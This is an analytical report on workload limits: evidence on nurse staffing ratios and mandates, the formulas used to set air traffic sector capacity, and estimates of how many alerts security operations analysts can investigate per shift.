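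The studies show that a ward's patients do worse when it has fewer nurses than usual. This may be the more useful finding for a manager deciding whether to call in another nurse tonight, but it gives a legislator little help in choosing between a limit of four patients per nurse and a limit of five.

### Whether harm rises steadily or from a threshold

Studies that count patients per nurse address the legislator's question more directly. *Nurse Staffing Ratios and Patient Outcomes in Pennsylvania* (Muir, 2026) combined a 2023 survey of 2,782 nurses with the records of 547,689 patients in 132 hospitals. Nurses on medical and surgical wards had 5.9 patients on average, ranging from three to nine across hospitals. Each extra patient per nurse was associated with 8% higher odds of death within 30 days (interval 3% to 13%), 4% higher odds of readmission, and 2% longer stays. Nurses with more patients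 were also more likely to report burnout and plans to leave.

This study compares hospitals at one time, so other differences between them could explain part of the result. Two results from Queensland suggest how much this may matter. Before the law, a comparison between hospitals there put the increase at 12% per patient. When McHugh and colleagues later followed changes in staffing over time, they found 7%. The intervals overlap, so the two may not really differ, but we would expect a drop if the better-staffed hospitals had other advantages too.

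All three figures come from models in which each extra patient multiplies the odds by the same amount. Suppose that 30 patients in 1,000 die when nurses have four each. If each extra patient raises the odds of death by 8%, about 32 die when nurses have five and 35 when they have six. The researchers assumed that going from eight patients to nine raises the odds by the same proportion as going from four to five. If care did collapse at some number of patients, a model of this kind would show a gradual rise in the odds instead of a sudden one.

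Each added patient may have a larger effect than the last. If the queueing model holds on a ward, a nurse who is nearly always busy will be late for urgent tasks much more often than one with some spare time.

The study that people usually cite for a threshold took place in eight French intensive care units, with 5,718 patients. Dall’Ora and colleagues give its results, which compare the risk of death with that on shifts when there was less than one patient per nurse:

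| Patients per nurse | Risk of death, as a multiple | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 | 1.9 | 0.7 to 4.6 |
| 1.5 to 2 | 2.0 | 0.8 to 5.0 |
| 2 to 2.5 | 2.3 | 0.9 to 5.8 |
| more than 2.5 | 3.5 | 1.3 to 9.1 |

The estimates rise at every step, and the intervals are so wide that a steady climb would fit them about as well as a sudden jump. 2.5 patients per nurse looks like a limit because only the last row is statistically significant. The same study's figures for doctors look more like a threshold, since the risk hardly changed up to 14 patients per doctor (multiples of 0.9 and 1.1) and doubled above that.

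On ordinary wards, patients seem to benefit from extra nurses even when the ward already has its usual number. Saville and colleagues tried several definitions of an understaffed day. For registered nurses, the link between understaffing and deaths became stronger when the cut-off was set above the ward's average. If extra nurses made no difference beyond the average, the link should have weakened, because days with enough nurses would have counted as understaffed. Morioka and colleagues tried six alternative cut-offs, from 15% below the ward's median to 15% above it, and each time found higher mortality among patients exposed to understaffing.

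An English study in Dall'Ora and colleagues' review suggests that mortality rises less with each additional patient. Among medical patients, mortality was 11% lower in hospitals where registered nurses had six patients or fewer than in those where they had ten or more. The two groups differ by at least four patients per nurse, so the difference is at most about 3% per additional patient.

### Missed care

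Nurses with too many patients have to leave some work undone or do it late. Researchers call this missed care, and it is the most likely way that a high ratio leads to a death. Someone has to be at the bedside to notice early signs of deterioration, and the Singapore timings suggest that nurses mostly notice them while giving other care. A nurse who skips a wash or rushes giving medicine may therefore lose a chance to see that something is wrong.

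Before Queensland's law, half of the nurses surveyed said they did not have enough staff to get the work done, and nearly a third said they had too few to detect early signs of deterioration, according to Aiken and colleagues. When hospitals there cut the number of patients per nurse by one, the odds that a nurse reported too little time to finish necessary care fell by 16%, and the odds of reporting too little time to detect changes in patients fell by 13%. In Ontario, nurses interviewed for the union OCHU-CUPE's report *Nurse-to-patient ratios in Ontario, Report 2026* (2026) described delayed care and the strain of deciding which patient to help first.

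The same nurses reported both how many patients they had and how much care they missed, which weakens this evidence because those who are unhappy at work may exaggerate both.

One result from the English rosters supports the idea without relying on anyone's opinion. Saville and colleagues split patients by how ill they were on admission, and found that ending understaffing would save far more lives among the less ill (about 4,900) than among the most ill (about 140). The less ill group is much larger, but the cost per life saved was also less than half that for the most ill. They suggest this may be because very ill patients have a high risk of dying whatever the nurses do, while the others tend to develop problems during their stay, when a nurse who notices early can still help.

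If low staffing harms patients because care is missed, nurses who know the ward should miss less than nurses who don't. In Saville and colleagues' study, filling gaps with temporary agency nurses saved 62% fewer lives than filling them with permanent staff. We can't tell from their figures whether unfamiliarity with the ward was the reason, but both kinds of nurse count equally in a patient-to-nurse ratio.

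### The dispute over mandates

More nurses probably mean fewer deaths, but a law may not be a good way to get them. Reviewers have gathered 36 studies of ratios and similar policies introduced by governments or hospitals. Most found no statistically significant improvement for patients. Some found fewer hospital infections and fewer deaths from treatable complications, but only in hospitals that had started with low staffing. The exception is Queensland, where deaths and lengths of stay fell more in hospitals with ratios than elsewhere.

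The effect on staffing is much clearer. In California, the number of patients per nurse fell by about one on average after the law. Registered nurses provided a larger share of care, although opponents had predicted that hospitals would replace them with cheaper staff. Aiken adds that there is no evidence of hospitals closing or cutting services because of the ratios. Nurses' pay rose by 8% or 9% after inflation, and hospitals' costs rose with it.

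If staffing improved and more nurses save lives, the timing of the studies may partly explain the missing benefit. Many Californian studies took 2003 as their starting point, when several hospitals had already begun hiring to meet the coming law, so their "before" figures include some of its effect. Nursing hours per patient were also rising in most countries without such a law, which narrows the difference between California and other places. And an effect of 7% per patient is easy to miss in a study of a few dozen hospitals. Aiken points out that the larger Californian studies found fewer deaths, while those with null results often measured falls and pressure sores, which hospitals record unreliably. She has argued for better staffing for decades and co-wrote the Queensland study, but her point about study size is fair.

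Since 2016, a narrower law in Massachusetts has required intensive care units to give each nurse no more than one or two patients, depending on how ill they are. Researchers compared units in six of the state's academic medical centres with units in 114 elsewhere, and found no difference in how staffing changed or in how patients fared. Critics of mandates cite this as a failure. Aiken replies that intensive care staffing varied little to begin with, especially in big teaching hospitals, and that nobody studied the smaller community hospitals, where the law was more likely to have an effect. The study shows that a minimum achieves very little when hospitals already meet it, but it can't show whether more nurses would have helped, because staffing changed no differently in Massachusetts than elsewhere.

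New York's intensive care units had more room to improve. Before the state's rule of two patients per nurse, they averaged 2.5 patients per nurse and ranged from 1.8 to 4.3.

Opponents also object that a ratio is "one size fits all". Five patients recovering from routine operations are less work than three who are confused and unsteady on their feet, but a fixed ratio treats the five as more work. Many hospitals adjust staffing from shift to shift using acuity tools, which score how ill each patient is. Supporters answer that a legal ratio is only a minimum. California requires hospitals to add nurses when patients are sicker, and Queensland uses ratios alongside its existing system for planning nurses' workload. The minimum protects patients on wards where planning has failed or the hospital has decided to save money. The finding that benefits appeared in hospitals with low initial staffing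 supports this reply, but it also means that hospitals already above the minimum should expect little benefit.

As alternatives to a ratio, eight US states require hospitals to have a staffing committee, and five require them to publish their staffing levels. Aiken writes that, according to the research, neither measure does much on its own to improve staffing.

In Pennsylvania the argument is mostly about money and recruitment. A bill to limit nurses on medical and surgical wards to four patients each passed the state's House of Representatives in 2023 and stalled in the Senate. Its sponsor intends to reintroduce it in the next session, according to Penn LDI's *Pennsylvania Nurses Are Overloaded, Putting Patients at Risk* (2026). Hospital executives say they could not recruit enough nurses to comply, particularly in rural areas. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania reply that nurses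 leave because of heavy workloads.

Muir estimates that a limit of four patients per nurse would save Pennsylvania's hospitals about $305 million a year, $239 million of it from shorter stays and the rest from lower staff turnover. The hospitals would have to weigh these savings against the pay of the many extra nurses they would need, since their nurses now care for an average of 5.9 patients each.

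Aiken doubts that four patients per nurse is the right limit to ask for. She argues that US regulation exists mainly to protect the public from unsafe care, and that bills setting this limit may require the best staffing rather than safe staffing. Care in California improved with a limit of five. Her doubt is also partly political, because a limit that almost every hospital in a state would break is hard to pass. Mortality appears to fall a little with each patient taken off a nurse's list, so the research doesn't point to an obvious limit.

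## How many aircraft a controller can handle

Air traffic managers calculate their limits from controllers' working time, whereas legislators negotiated the limits on patients per nurse. The best-known calculation is the original rule for the US Monitor Alert Parameter (MAP), the forecast aircraft count at which managers receive a warning about a sector. The rule gives most sectors a MAP of 5 to 18 aircraft. Later methods count more kinds of work and differ considerably on how much of a controller's time that work may fill.

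### The 36-second rule

The rule allows 36 seconds of a controller's time for each flight. A controller who did nothing else could accept one aircraft every 36 seconds, or 100 an hour. Multiplying that rate by the average stay gives the number in the sector at once, so

MAP value = average flight time in the sector, in seconds ÷ 36

The FAA capped the result at 18 aircraft, which the formula reaches at about 11 minutes. Control centres could raise or lower the result by up to three aircraft.

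ICAO's *Determining Sector Capacity* (2024), the training material for a workshop in Nigeria, works through an example. An observer counts 15 flights in 15 minutes, which spend a total of 120 minutes in the sector, an average of eight minutes each. The planner divides this average, 480 seconds, by 36 to get 13.3 and rounds down to 13. The planner then adjusts for local conditions such as terrain, military airspace and climbing traffic, which in this example lowers the number to 12 aircraft.

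There are two accounts of where the 36 seconds came from. *Airspace Capacity* (2025), ICAO's record of questions and answers from a workshop that year, reports that Vern Payne, answering for the FAA, said observers had sat behind controllers with stopwatches. Slides from ICAO instead calculate the figure from the FAA's assumption that a sector works best with no more than 25 aircraft in any 15 minutes, dividing 900 seconds by 25. The result is the time available for each aircraft, which equals the time each aircraft needs only if a controller with 25 of them has no time to spare.

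The rule also allows 36 seconds per flight, however long the flight stays in the sector. This suits work done once per flight, such as accepting the aircraft from the neighbouring sector, but a controller has to keep checking an aircraft for as long as it is there. Without the cap, a sector that takes 20 minutes to cross would get a value of 33.

Local staff often overrode the formula. In *Analyzing the Operational Capacity Effects of the Monitor Alert Paramater (MAP)*, Hanson, Gulding and Afshar compared calculated values with those in use at the Miami control centre in 2015. The centre used 10 aircraft in one sector where the formula gave 18, and 15 in another where it gave 10.6. The FAA permitted changes of more than three aircraft, such as these, through a separate process.

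In the sector with the value of 10, flights stayed 15.5 minutes on average, but half of them left within 10.4 minutes. A few long flights raised the average and therefore the calculated capacity. The calculated capacity also depended on the week sampled. Over seven ordinary weeks in one autumn, it varied by 1.9 aircraft per sector on average and by as much as 4.6. Hanson and colleagues concluded that staff had already recognised the formula's shortcomings and corrected for them from experience.

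### The present American threshold

The FAA's *Method for Calculating Monitor Alert Parameters* has since replaced the flight-time table with a workload-based method, which the agency developed with the research organisation MITRE and wrote into its standing order in February 2019. ICAO still teaches the old formula because a centre with little data can use it.

The current method starts with a list of a controller's tasks and the time each one takes. Analysts add up the task times in every 15-minute period and set the threshold at 90% of the time available, or 810 seconds out of 900. They also sort the traffic by complexity and give each type its own alert value, based on the highest counts that controllers have handled. The sector's MAP value is the average of these alert values, weighted by how often each type occurs. In ICAO's example, the alert values range from 17 to 22 and the weighted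 average is 20.

*Monitor Alert Parameter*, a section of the FAA's current order, defines this threshold as a trigger for notifying staff that a sector's efficiency may suffer, and exceeding it breaks no rule. Software forecasts traffic and compares it with the threshold, and traffic managers should look between one and a half and two and a half hours ahead. If the forecast for any minute is above the threshold, the software flags the whole 15-minute period. *A New Approach* (2014) criticises this because one busy minute may be a poor guide to the workload in the other 14.

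A red alert means the forecast is above the threshold. Managers must then tell the affected area what to expect and what they recommend, and log the alert and the action taken, "if any". According to Hanson and colleagues, managers usually accept the extra traffic for a short time, split the sector in two or assign another controller. If these steps are not enough, they can space aircraft further apart, reroute them or keep them on the ground.

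### Four kinds of work

The time-budget formula of Welch and colleagues comes from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US research centre. The later version in Welch, Cho and colleagues (2013), in *Sector Workload Model for Benefits Analysis and Convective Weather Capacity Prediction*, gives the workload intensity G of the team in a sector as

G = b + N × r/P + N × h/T + k × N²/Q

N is the number of aircraft in the sector at that moment. The four terms are:

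- **Background work, b.** This is the share of time that goes on tasks unrelated to the number of aircraft, such as looking at weather forecasts.
- **Recurring work, N × r/P.** Each aircraft needs r seconds of attention in every period of P seconds. The team scans the traffic, checks that aircraft are following their instructions and updates flight plans.
- **Hand-offs, N × h/T.** Each flight needs h seconds for its arrival and departure, spread over the T seconds it spends in the sector. This is the only term in the original MAP rule.
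- **Conflicts, k × N²/Q.** The team has to find pairs of aircraft that would come too close, turn one away and return it to its route. Twice as many aircraft bring about four times as many conflicts. Q is the volume of the sector, so squeezing the same traffic into half the space doubles them. The constant k depends on the required separation, how fast aircraft approach each other, and how long a conflict takes to resolve.

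Welch and colleagues set background work at 10% and the checking period at 600 seconds. With those values, the task times that best matched the traffic in real sectors were 9 seconds of recurring work per period and 14 seconds for the hand-offs.

The training example had 13 aircraft, each staying 480 seconds. Recurring work takes 13 × 9 ÷ 600, or 19.5% of the team's time, and hand-offs take 13 × 14 ÷ 480, or 37.9%. With the background work, the team is busy for about 67% of the time, not counting any work on conflicts.

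*En Route Sector Capacity Model* (Welch, 2015), the project's final report, takes its 80% limit from Schmidt's simulations. That leaves about 13% of the team's time, or nearly eight minutes an hour, for conflicts. With no conflicts, the team would reach 80% at just under 16 aircraft. The old rule's value of 13 is therefore reasonable for this sector, even though the rule leaves out most of the work.

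The limit also depends on the sector's size. With the task times from the 2015 report, a team can handle 18 aircraft in a sector of 10,000 cubic nautical miles, the most common size, if the aircraft fly level and stay eight minutes. In a sector a fifth of that size, with the same flight times, the team can handle only 12, because conflicts take up much more of its time. The old MAP formula gives 13 for both sectors because it doesn't account for size.

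### How well the model fits

The traffic data came from 2007, the busiest year in US airspace up to then. Welch and colleagues took the ten busiest days at each of 20 control centres and found the peak number of aircraft in each sector on each day, for a total of 9,170 sector-days. In the fitted model, the average sector has a capacity of 17.8 aircraft. On about 95% of sector-days, the peak was at or below the model's capacity for that sector.

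The 95% figure is less impressive than it seems, because the researchers adjusted the fitting process until roughly that share of peaks fell under the line. A better test is how close the line lies to the peaks. In the 2015 version, capacity exceeded the peak by an average of 5.9 aircraft, compared with 6.8 for a MAP formula fitted to the same data. Much of the remaining gap reflects sectors that had little traffic, since the median peak was only 13 aircraft.

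The model is much less reliable on how the work divides between tasks. In 2015, Welch refitted it without background work, reasoning that a team can postpone housekeeping during a short peak. He also added extra recurring work for aircraft that climb or descend. The average capacity barely changed, at 17.5 aircraft, but the task times changed a great deal. The table applies both sets of task times to the 13 aircraft in the training example, assuming level flight.

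| Share of the team's time | 2013 values | 2015 values |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 10.0% | 0% |
| Recurring work | 19.5% | 36.8% |
| Hand-offs | 37.9% | 8.7% |
| Total before conflicts | 67.4% | 45.5% |

Hand-offs would be the task to automate based on the 2013 values, but recurring checks would be based on the 2015 values. Welch recommends automating the checks. The 2015 search tried 2.56 million combinations of task times, and recurring work dominated in nearly all of the best-fitting ones. But those combinations were all tested in one form of the model, and the result changed between 2013 and 2015 partly because the form changed.

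The two versions would also give different capacities for airspace unlike today's. Welch calculates a capacity of 28 aircraft for a very long, tube-shaped sector where hand-offs and conflicts are negligible, while the 2013 values would give 46. A model fitted to existing sectors can predict their capacity well and still predict the capacity of a new design poorly.

### What peak traffic can say about safety

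Welch and colleagues fitted the model to aircraft counts, flight times and sector sizes. They did not use records of mistakes or near misses, or ask controllers how hard they were working. The fit therefore shows how many aircraft teams have handled on busy days, but not how close any of those teams came to losing track of one.

The peaks were also very short. On 1 July 2007, one of the busier New York sectors, with a MAP value of 15, reached 18 aircraft, its capacity under the model. It stayed at 18 for 36 seconds, and the busy spell lasted about seven minutes. Across the New York centre that day, no peak above 13 aircraft lasted longer than 2.2 minutes. Welch therefore describes the model's capacity as a best case, for an experienced team handling a short burst of traffic in favourable conditions. A team that can handle 18 aircraft for half a minute might not be able to keep that up for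 an hour.

Another problem is that managers were using the MAP to limit traffic while the data were being collected. If they kept a sector below 18 aircraft, we can't tell from its peaks whether the team could have handled 22. Welch thinks the effect is modest, because centres adjusted their thresholds, large sectors were rarely full, and the threshold was too high to limit traffic in the smallest sectors. But the report also suggests that this effect is probably why the MAP formula fits the data better than a formula based only on recurring work.

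The data can't confirm the 80% limit either, so the limit has to come from watching controllers. If the true limit were 70%, fitting would shorten every task time by an eighth and produce the same capacities.

A safety limit would need evidence on how often errors happen at different traffic levels. ICAO's manual, as quoted in the 2024 training material, recommends checking any calculated capacity against controllers' feedback, direct observation, and incident reports in which heavy workload played a part. It also advises centres to phase in any large increase in capacity. Incident reports won't give a simple ceiling, because accidents such as the one at Überlingen also happen when there are few aircraft.

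### European counts and the 70% threshold

European planners commonly state a sector's capacity as the number of aircraft that can enter it per hour. This number is easy to forecast from flight plans, but it doesn't show whether aircraft arrive close together. If 40 aircraft enter a sector in an hour and each stays 12 minutes, the sector holds eight aircraft on average. But if 20 of the 40 arrive within the same ten minutes, at least 20 are in the sector at once.

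An occupancy count, the number of aircraft in the sector at a given moment, shows this. It requires a forecast of each flight's route and speed as well as its entry time, and *Methods to Describe Sector Capacity* points out that it still treats every aircraft alike. The two counts work best together. EUROCONTROL, the organisation that coordinates traffic flows across Europe, has worked out standard, warning and risk levels of occupancy for each hourly entry count. It has also arranged a trial in which control centres, including those in London, Lisbon and Warsaw, can ask for limits on both counts at once.

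EUROCONTROL offers its member states a simulation called CAPAN to find how many aircraft can enter a sector each hour. *EUROCONTROL NM CAPAN Methodology*, by Russo, describes the method. Analysts run real flight plans through a model of the sector, usually for 24 hours of traffic, and repeat the run with changes such as different entry times. Each event, such as a pilot's first radio call, triggers tasks of known length. The analysts then plot working time against the number of aircraft entering per hour. The sector reaches its capacity when the controller's recorded work fills 70% of the hour, or 42 minutes.

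The other 18 minutes are for recovery and for work that the simulation can't time as separate events, such as general monitoring of the radar screen. EUROCONTROL arrived at the 70% figure by tuning the early simulations alongside exercises with real controllers. At least two working controllers from each unit check the routes, procedures and task times before anyone uses the results. Russo classes anything from 54% to 69% as heavy load, so the capacity figure is the point where heavy load becomes overload.

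Brazil's formula, as shown in ICAO's slides, replaces the 36 seconds in the old American formula with the time the controller spends on radio calls for each flight. In the slides' example, a flight stays in the sector for 12 minutes (720 seconds) and needs six calls of nine seconds, or 54 seconds. The formula allows calls to take up 60% of the controller's time, so the limit is 720 × 0.6 ÷ 54, or eight aircraft. The MAP table gives 18 for the same 12 minutes.

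| Method | Limit on working time | Work that counts towards it |
|---|---|---|
| Original MAP rule | 100% | 36 seconds per flight |
| Present FAA method | 90% | Timed tasks, including scanning the radar |
| Lincoln Laboratory model | 80% | Background, recurring, hand-off and conflict work |
| EUROCONTROL simulation | 70% | Timed tasks, but not general monitoring |
| Brazilian formula | 60% with radar | Radio calls |

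At the 2025 workshop, several people asked why the FAA's limit was so much higher than the rest. Payne replied that American systems automate more of the coordination, which leaves controllers more time for keeping aircraft apart. That may be part of the reason, but automation should mostly shorten tasks, and it is less clear why it would let a controller be busy for more of the hour. Another possible reason is that the FAA includes scanning among its timed tasks, while EUROCONTROL leaves general monitoring in the unused 30%. A controller at 90% on the American list could be about as busy as one at 70% on the European list, so copying a percentage without its task list could be misleading.

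### One controller or a team

Some of the gap between 8 aircraft and 18 may exist because the figures cover different numbers of people. The Brazilian figure is for one controller, while a MAP value is for a sector, where up to three people may be working. The Lincoln Laboratory model measures the whole team's time, and EUROCONTROL's analysts can simulate a sector with one controller or two.

Two controllers with 12 aircraft look after all 12 together and divide the tasks, so each still has to know about traffic that the other is dealing with. Dividing the number of aircraft by the number of controllers therefore makes the job look easier than it is. Controllers also differ in skill, but Payne said that most methods are based on a controller of average skill and leave the supervisor, who knows the staff, to adjust on the day.

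When traffic permanently outgrows a sector, managers usually divide the airspace so that each team has its own aircraft. In January 2025 the FAA split a busy sector of the Jacksonville centre at about 37,000 feet. The old sector had a peak capacity of 21 aircraft. The lower sector now has a peak capacity of 20 and the upper sector 21, according to ICAO's slides. Total capacity almost doubled, but the airspace now needs two teams, and neither handles more aircraft than the old one did.

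Each further split of a sector brings a smaller gain. Aircraft cross a small sector quickly, so its team spends more time on hand-offs for each aircraft in the sector, and conflicts are more frequent in crowded airspace. In the 2013 model, about 120 aircraft an hour can pass through a sector of 5,000 cubic nautical miles, but only about 50 can pass through one of 2,000.

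## How many alerts a security analyst can investigate

No law or standard limits the number of alerts assigned to a security analyst. An analyst who spends 60% of an eight-hour shift on alerts can get through about 14 if each takes 20 minutes, or 57 if each takes five. In surveys published by security companies, a handful of staff face thousands of alerts a day, but they can look closely at only a small fraction of them.

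The closest thing to a norm is the team size suggested by Crowley (2025) in *SANS SOC Survey 2025*, a report from a security training organisation. He suggests planning for ten full-time staff, the most common answer when SOC leaders ask how many people they need. Besides investigating alerts, those ten respond to incidents, study threats and maintain the tools. In the 79% of SOCs that run around the clock, far fewer are on duty at once. Keeping one seat filled for all 168 hours of the week takes just over four people working 40 hours each, so ten people can fill about two seats.

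### From detection to closure

*99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) distinguishes alerts, which individual security tools produce, from alarms, which a central system raises after correlating several alerts. Most writers use "alert" for both. To investigate either, an analyst has to find out whether the suspicious activity is still going on, what was running on the machine, and whether there is an innocent explanation. The analyst then closes the alert or escalates it, often following a written procedure called a playbook.

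An attack on a research centre at the University of Illinois shows how long these steps can take when the threat is real. Yang, Chen and colleagues reconstructed it from the SOC's records in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*. At 3:42 one morning in November 2021, an attacker got into a database server through a username that had no password. The break-in triggered no alert. The first alert came at 3:44, when the attacker used the server to scan 250 outside machines within five seconds.

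An analyst recognised the attack at 7:11, after about 1,100 alerts, and immediately cut the server off. About an hour later, outside security companies confirmed that a file on it was malicious. By 6 p.m. the SOC had blocked outside access to this type of database on certain servers. Analysts needed other teams' help to recover a copy of the server for forensic work, and did not get one until 23 December.

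Most alerts end at triage and take far less time. Kohgadai (2026), in *State of AI in the SOC 2026*, reports waiting and investigation times from a survey of 250 security leaders and practitioners. Lemon (2025), in the *SANS 2025 Detection and Response Survey*, asked how long after detecting a threat organisations take to contain it or establish its extent.

| Stage | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|
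| Waiting for an analyst | Median 23 minutes, mean 55 | Kohgadai |
| Thorough investigation | Median about 45 minutes, mean 75 | Kohgadai |
| Containing a confirmed threat or establishing its extent | Minutes in 40% of organisations, hours in 38% | Lemon |
| Full investigation after a successful attack | Mean 53 days, maximum 253 | Yang and colleagues |

Only the last row comes from a SOC's own records, and it covers just 28 attacks. The other rows come from survey responses. None of them gives the time an analyst takes to make a first triage decision, which is the figure a SOC most needs when it sets the number of alerts per analyst.

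### Why the volume surveys disagree

Three companies that sell security products have paid for the most widely quoted surveys of alert volume. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, ran one for Crogl, which sells an AI platform for security operations centers (SOCs) and announced the results in *New Research Reveals Enterprises Investigate Just 37% of Daily Security Alerts* (2026). Vectra AI's *Alert Fatigue in Cybersecurity* reports the second. Prophet Security, which also sells AI for SOCs, commissioned both the 2026 survey that Kohgadai describes and an earlier one, covered in Kohgadai's *6 Key Takeaways from the AI in SOC Survey Report* (2025). Kohgadai is the company's director of product marketing.

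| Survey | Respondents | Alerts per organisation per day | Share not dealt with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ponemon for Crogl, 2026 | 649 | 4,330 | 63% |
| Vectra AI, 2026 | 1,450 | 2,992 | 63% |
| Prophet Security, 2025 | 282 | 960 | 40% |
| Prophet Security, 2026 | 250 | Mean near 1,000, median about 100 | 28% |

These companies gain if buyers believe that people can't keep up with alerts. The figures may still be accurate, but the respondents reported their own numbers and nobody checked them against logs.

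Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in the size of the companies surveyed. In the 2026 Prophet survey, the mean is about ten times the median because a few very large organisations receive most of the alerts. The 2025 survey found 3,181 alerts a day in companies with at least 20,000 employees, and Channel Insider's *Security Teams are Drowning in Alerts, Turning to AI* reports about 500 in smaller ones. A survey that includes more large companies will therefore have a much higher average, even if every respondent answers accurately.

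The count also depends on where in the process someone takes it, so one SOC could truthfully give several different numbers in a survey. At the Illinois centre, one network monitoring tool produced about 25,000 alerts a day between December 2020 and July 2022. Software dealt with 45% of them, leaving nearly 14,000 a day for a SOC of nine people. The tool had already merged many alerts by recording a scan of hundreds of machines as a single alert. When Yang and colleagues counted each scanned machine separately, the total rose to about 86,000 a day.

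Managers can also lower the number of alerts by switching off detection rules. In the 2026 Prophet survey, 40% of respondents said they had done this, or might, because they lacked the staff to investigate the alerts. A SOC that did this would report fewer alerts and a smaller share uninvestigated, even though its analysts investigated no more alerts than before.

The term "not dealt with" is just as imprecise. In Vectra AI's 2023 survey, teams received 4,484 alerts a day and could not act on 67% of them, so they dealt with about 1,480. If teams left alerts only for lack of time, a team with the same capacity should have dealt with about half of the 2,992 alerts in the 2026 survey, but the reported share was 37%. The two samples may differ, but respondents may also be counting alerts they saw and judged unimportant as "unaddressed".

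These numbers become less reliable as people repeat them. Vectra AI lists 2,992 as the industry benchmark for alerts per analyst per day, although it is the average for a whole organisation. The academic paper *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) cites the company's 2023 figures as plain facts about SOCs. SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), which another AI vendor sponsored, cites the 2025 SANS survey for the claims that two-thirds of teams can't keep pace with alerts and that nearly half of alerts go uninvestigated. Crowley's report on that survey contains neither figure and gives no alert volumes.

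The next edition, *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), doesn't fill the gap. It reports that the number of incidents handled has been the most common measure of SOC performance for ten years running, and 70% of respondents use it. Crowley objects that this measures only how busy a SOC is, not whether it caught the right threats in time.

### Two minutes per alert

According to TechSpective, the average organisation in the Ponemon survey has seven IT staff managing its 4,330 daily alerts. If they investigate 37%, that is about 1,600 a day, or 229 each. In an eight-hour day with no breaks and no other work, each person would have about two minutes per alert. But alerts arrive every day, and if each person works five days a week, only five of the seven are at work on an average day. Each would then have 320 alerts to investigate, with about 90 seconds per alert.

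Two minutes is hardly enough time for the lookups Banstola and colleagues described, which span unconnected systems. At 45 minutes each, the median in the 2026 Prophet survey, investigating 1,600 alerts a day would take 1,200 hours, or 150 people working eight-hour shifts. "Investigated" must have different meanings in the two surveys.

Prophet's own figures are at least possible. A SOC that receives the median 100 alerts a day and investigates 78% of them for 45 minutes each needs about 58 hours of work a day, or just over seven full shifts. About 65% of the SOCs in that survey have at least ten analysts.

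There are several ways to explain the Ponemon figures:

- Software may do much of the work. Of the organisations with a SOC, 57% already use AI in it, and a respondent might count an alert that a program checked and closed as investigated.
- Analysts may deal with many alerts at once. Someone who looked into the Illinois break-in as a single case could say that they had investigated 1,101 alerts.
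- "Investigated" may mean that a person read the alert's title and closed it.
- Other people may share the work. Only about a third of the organisations keep security operations in-house, so an outside provider may investigate many of the alerts.

Dividing the average number of alerts by the average number of staff can also be misleading. Suppose one SOC has 8,000 alerts and 12 staff, and another has 100 alerts and two staff. The averages are 4,050 alerts and seven staff, which suggests 579 alerts per person, but the actual figures are 667 at the first SOC and 50 at the second.

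The Vectra survey has a similar problem. Techzine's *AI does not save SOC teams from the signal-to-noise malaise* reports that the surveyed teams spend an average of 2.5 hours a day on triage. That allows about eight seconds for each of the roughly 1,100 alerts they deal with if the figure is for the whole team, or about two minutes if it is for each of 15 people.

*Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026) tested whether 12 employees of a security operations centre (SOC) could tell which real alarms from their own organisation indicated a security problem. They were right 83% of the time but could rarely justify their answers correctly. Experienced staff may recognise familiar alerts without working through the evidence, so a quick decision can still be correct. But nobody can later check how they reached the decision, even if it was wrong.

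### What analysts mean by a false positive

The time an analyst spends investigating a harmless alert depends partly on why it is harmless. Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 SOC practitioners and interviewed 21 at seven SOCs, most of them in Britain. The 99% in their paper's title comes from an interview with one lead analyst and was not measured. The analyst said that 99% of the SOC's alarms were false positives but "we still have to look at them".

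The survey answers looked contradictory. Fourteen of the 20 respondents agreed that their tools often produced false positives, and two disagreed. Yet respondents were evenly split on whether intrusion detection systems, which raise many of these alerts, were inadequate. An earlier interview study by Kokulu and colleagues had found that SOC staff did not consider false positives a significant problem.

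A possible explanation from the interviews is that analysts used "false positive" for two different things. Sometimes a tool is wrong because its rule is too broad or badly written. In other cases the tool correctly detects what it is supposed to detect, but the organisation has a legitimate reason for the activity. The interviewees called this a benign trigger, and Alahmadi and colleagues concluded that most alarms described as false positives were of this kind. One example was a rule that correctly reported outdated versions of Java, which many companies had decided to keep using.

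The distinction matters for workload because the remedies differ. An engineer can rewrite a bad rule, but dealing with a benign trigger usually requires knowledge of the organisation. Some alerts are hard to deal with either way. One analyst described a customer whose product listing contained the words "drop table", also a database command that deletes data. Every sale set off an alarm for a database attack, and the SOC couldn't switch the rule off because real attacks use the same words.

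An analyst who knows about such a customer can close the alarm in seconds, while a newcomer may spend a long time on it. At another SOC, analysts put a lot of work into investigating a surge of unusual network traffic, which the networking team sitting next to them couldn't explain either. The cause was a new security tool that someone had installed without telling the SOC. Analysts at outside providers have a harder time, because they see only the logs and network diagrams that the customer shares. They also tend to forward doubtful alarms to the customer to investigate, because they want to avoid looking incompetent.

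Yang and colleagues later found that benign triggers made up at least 49% of the 14.4 million alerts in the second part of the study at the Illinois centre. Another 27% were failed attack attempts, and the researchers couldn't classify 24%. Only 0.01% belonged to successful attacks. These shares come from one tool on an unusually open research network, so the mix may be quite different at other SOCs.

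Conklin and colleagues write that analysts rationally learn to ignore types of alert that can be explained by harmless local activity, citing Alahmadi and colleagues and a 2025 *ACM Computing Surveys* review of alert fatigue. This saves time, but analysts may only glance at an attack that resembles familiar activity.

### Alerts per shift

The time budget from the earlier sections gives a more useful number than the surveys. Suppose an analyst can be busy for at most 80% of an eight-hour shift, and handovers, meetings and adjusting detection rules take up 20% of the shift. That leaves 60%, or 288 minutes, for alerts.

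| Average time per alert | Alerts completed per shift |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 144 |
| 5 minutes | 57 |
| 20 minutes | 14 |
| 45 minutes | 6 |
| 75 minutes | 3 |

Most security operations centers (SOCs) receive a mixture of alerts that need only triage and alerts that need further investigation. If every alert takes five minutes to triage and one in ten needs another 45 minutes of investigation, the average is 9.5 minutes per alert and the analyst completes 30 alerts. If one in four needs the longer investigation, the analyst completes 17. To set a sensible number of alerts per analyst, a SOC therefore has to measure how often triage leads to an investigation, as well as how long triage and investigation each take.

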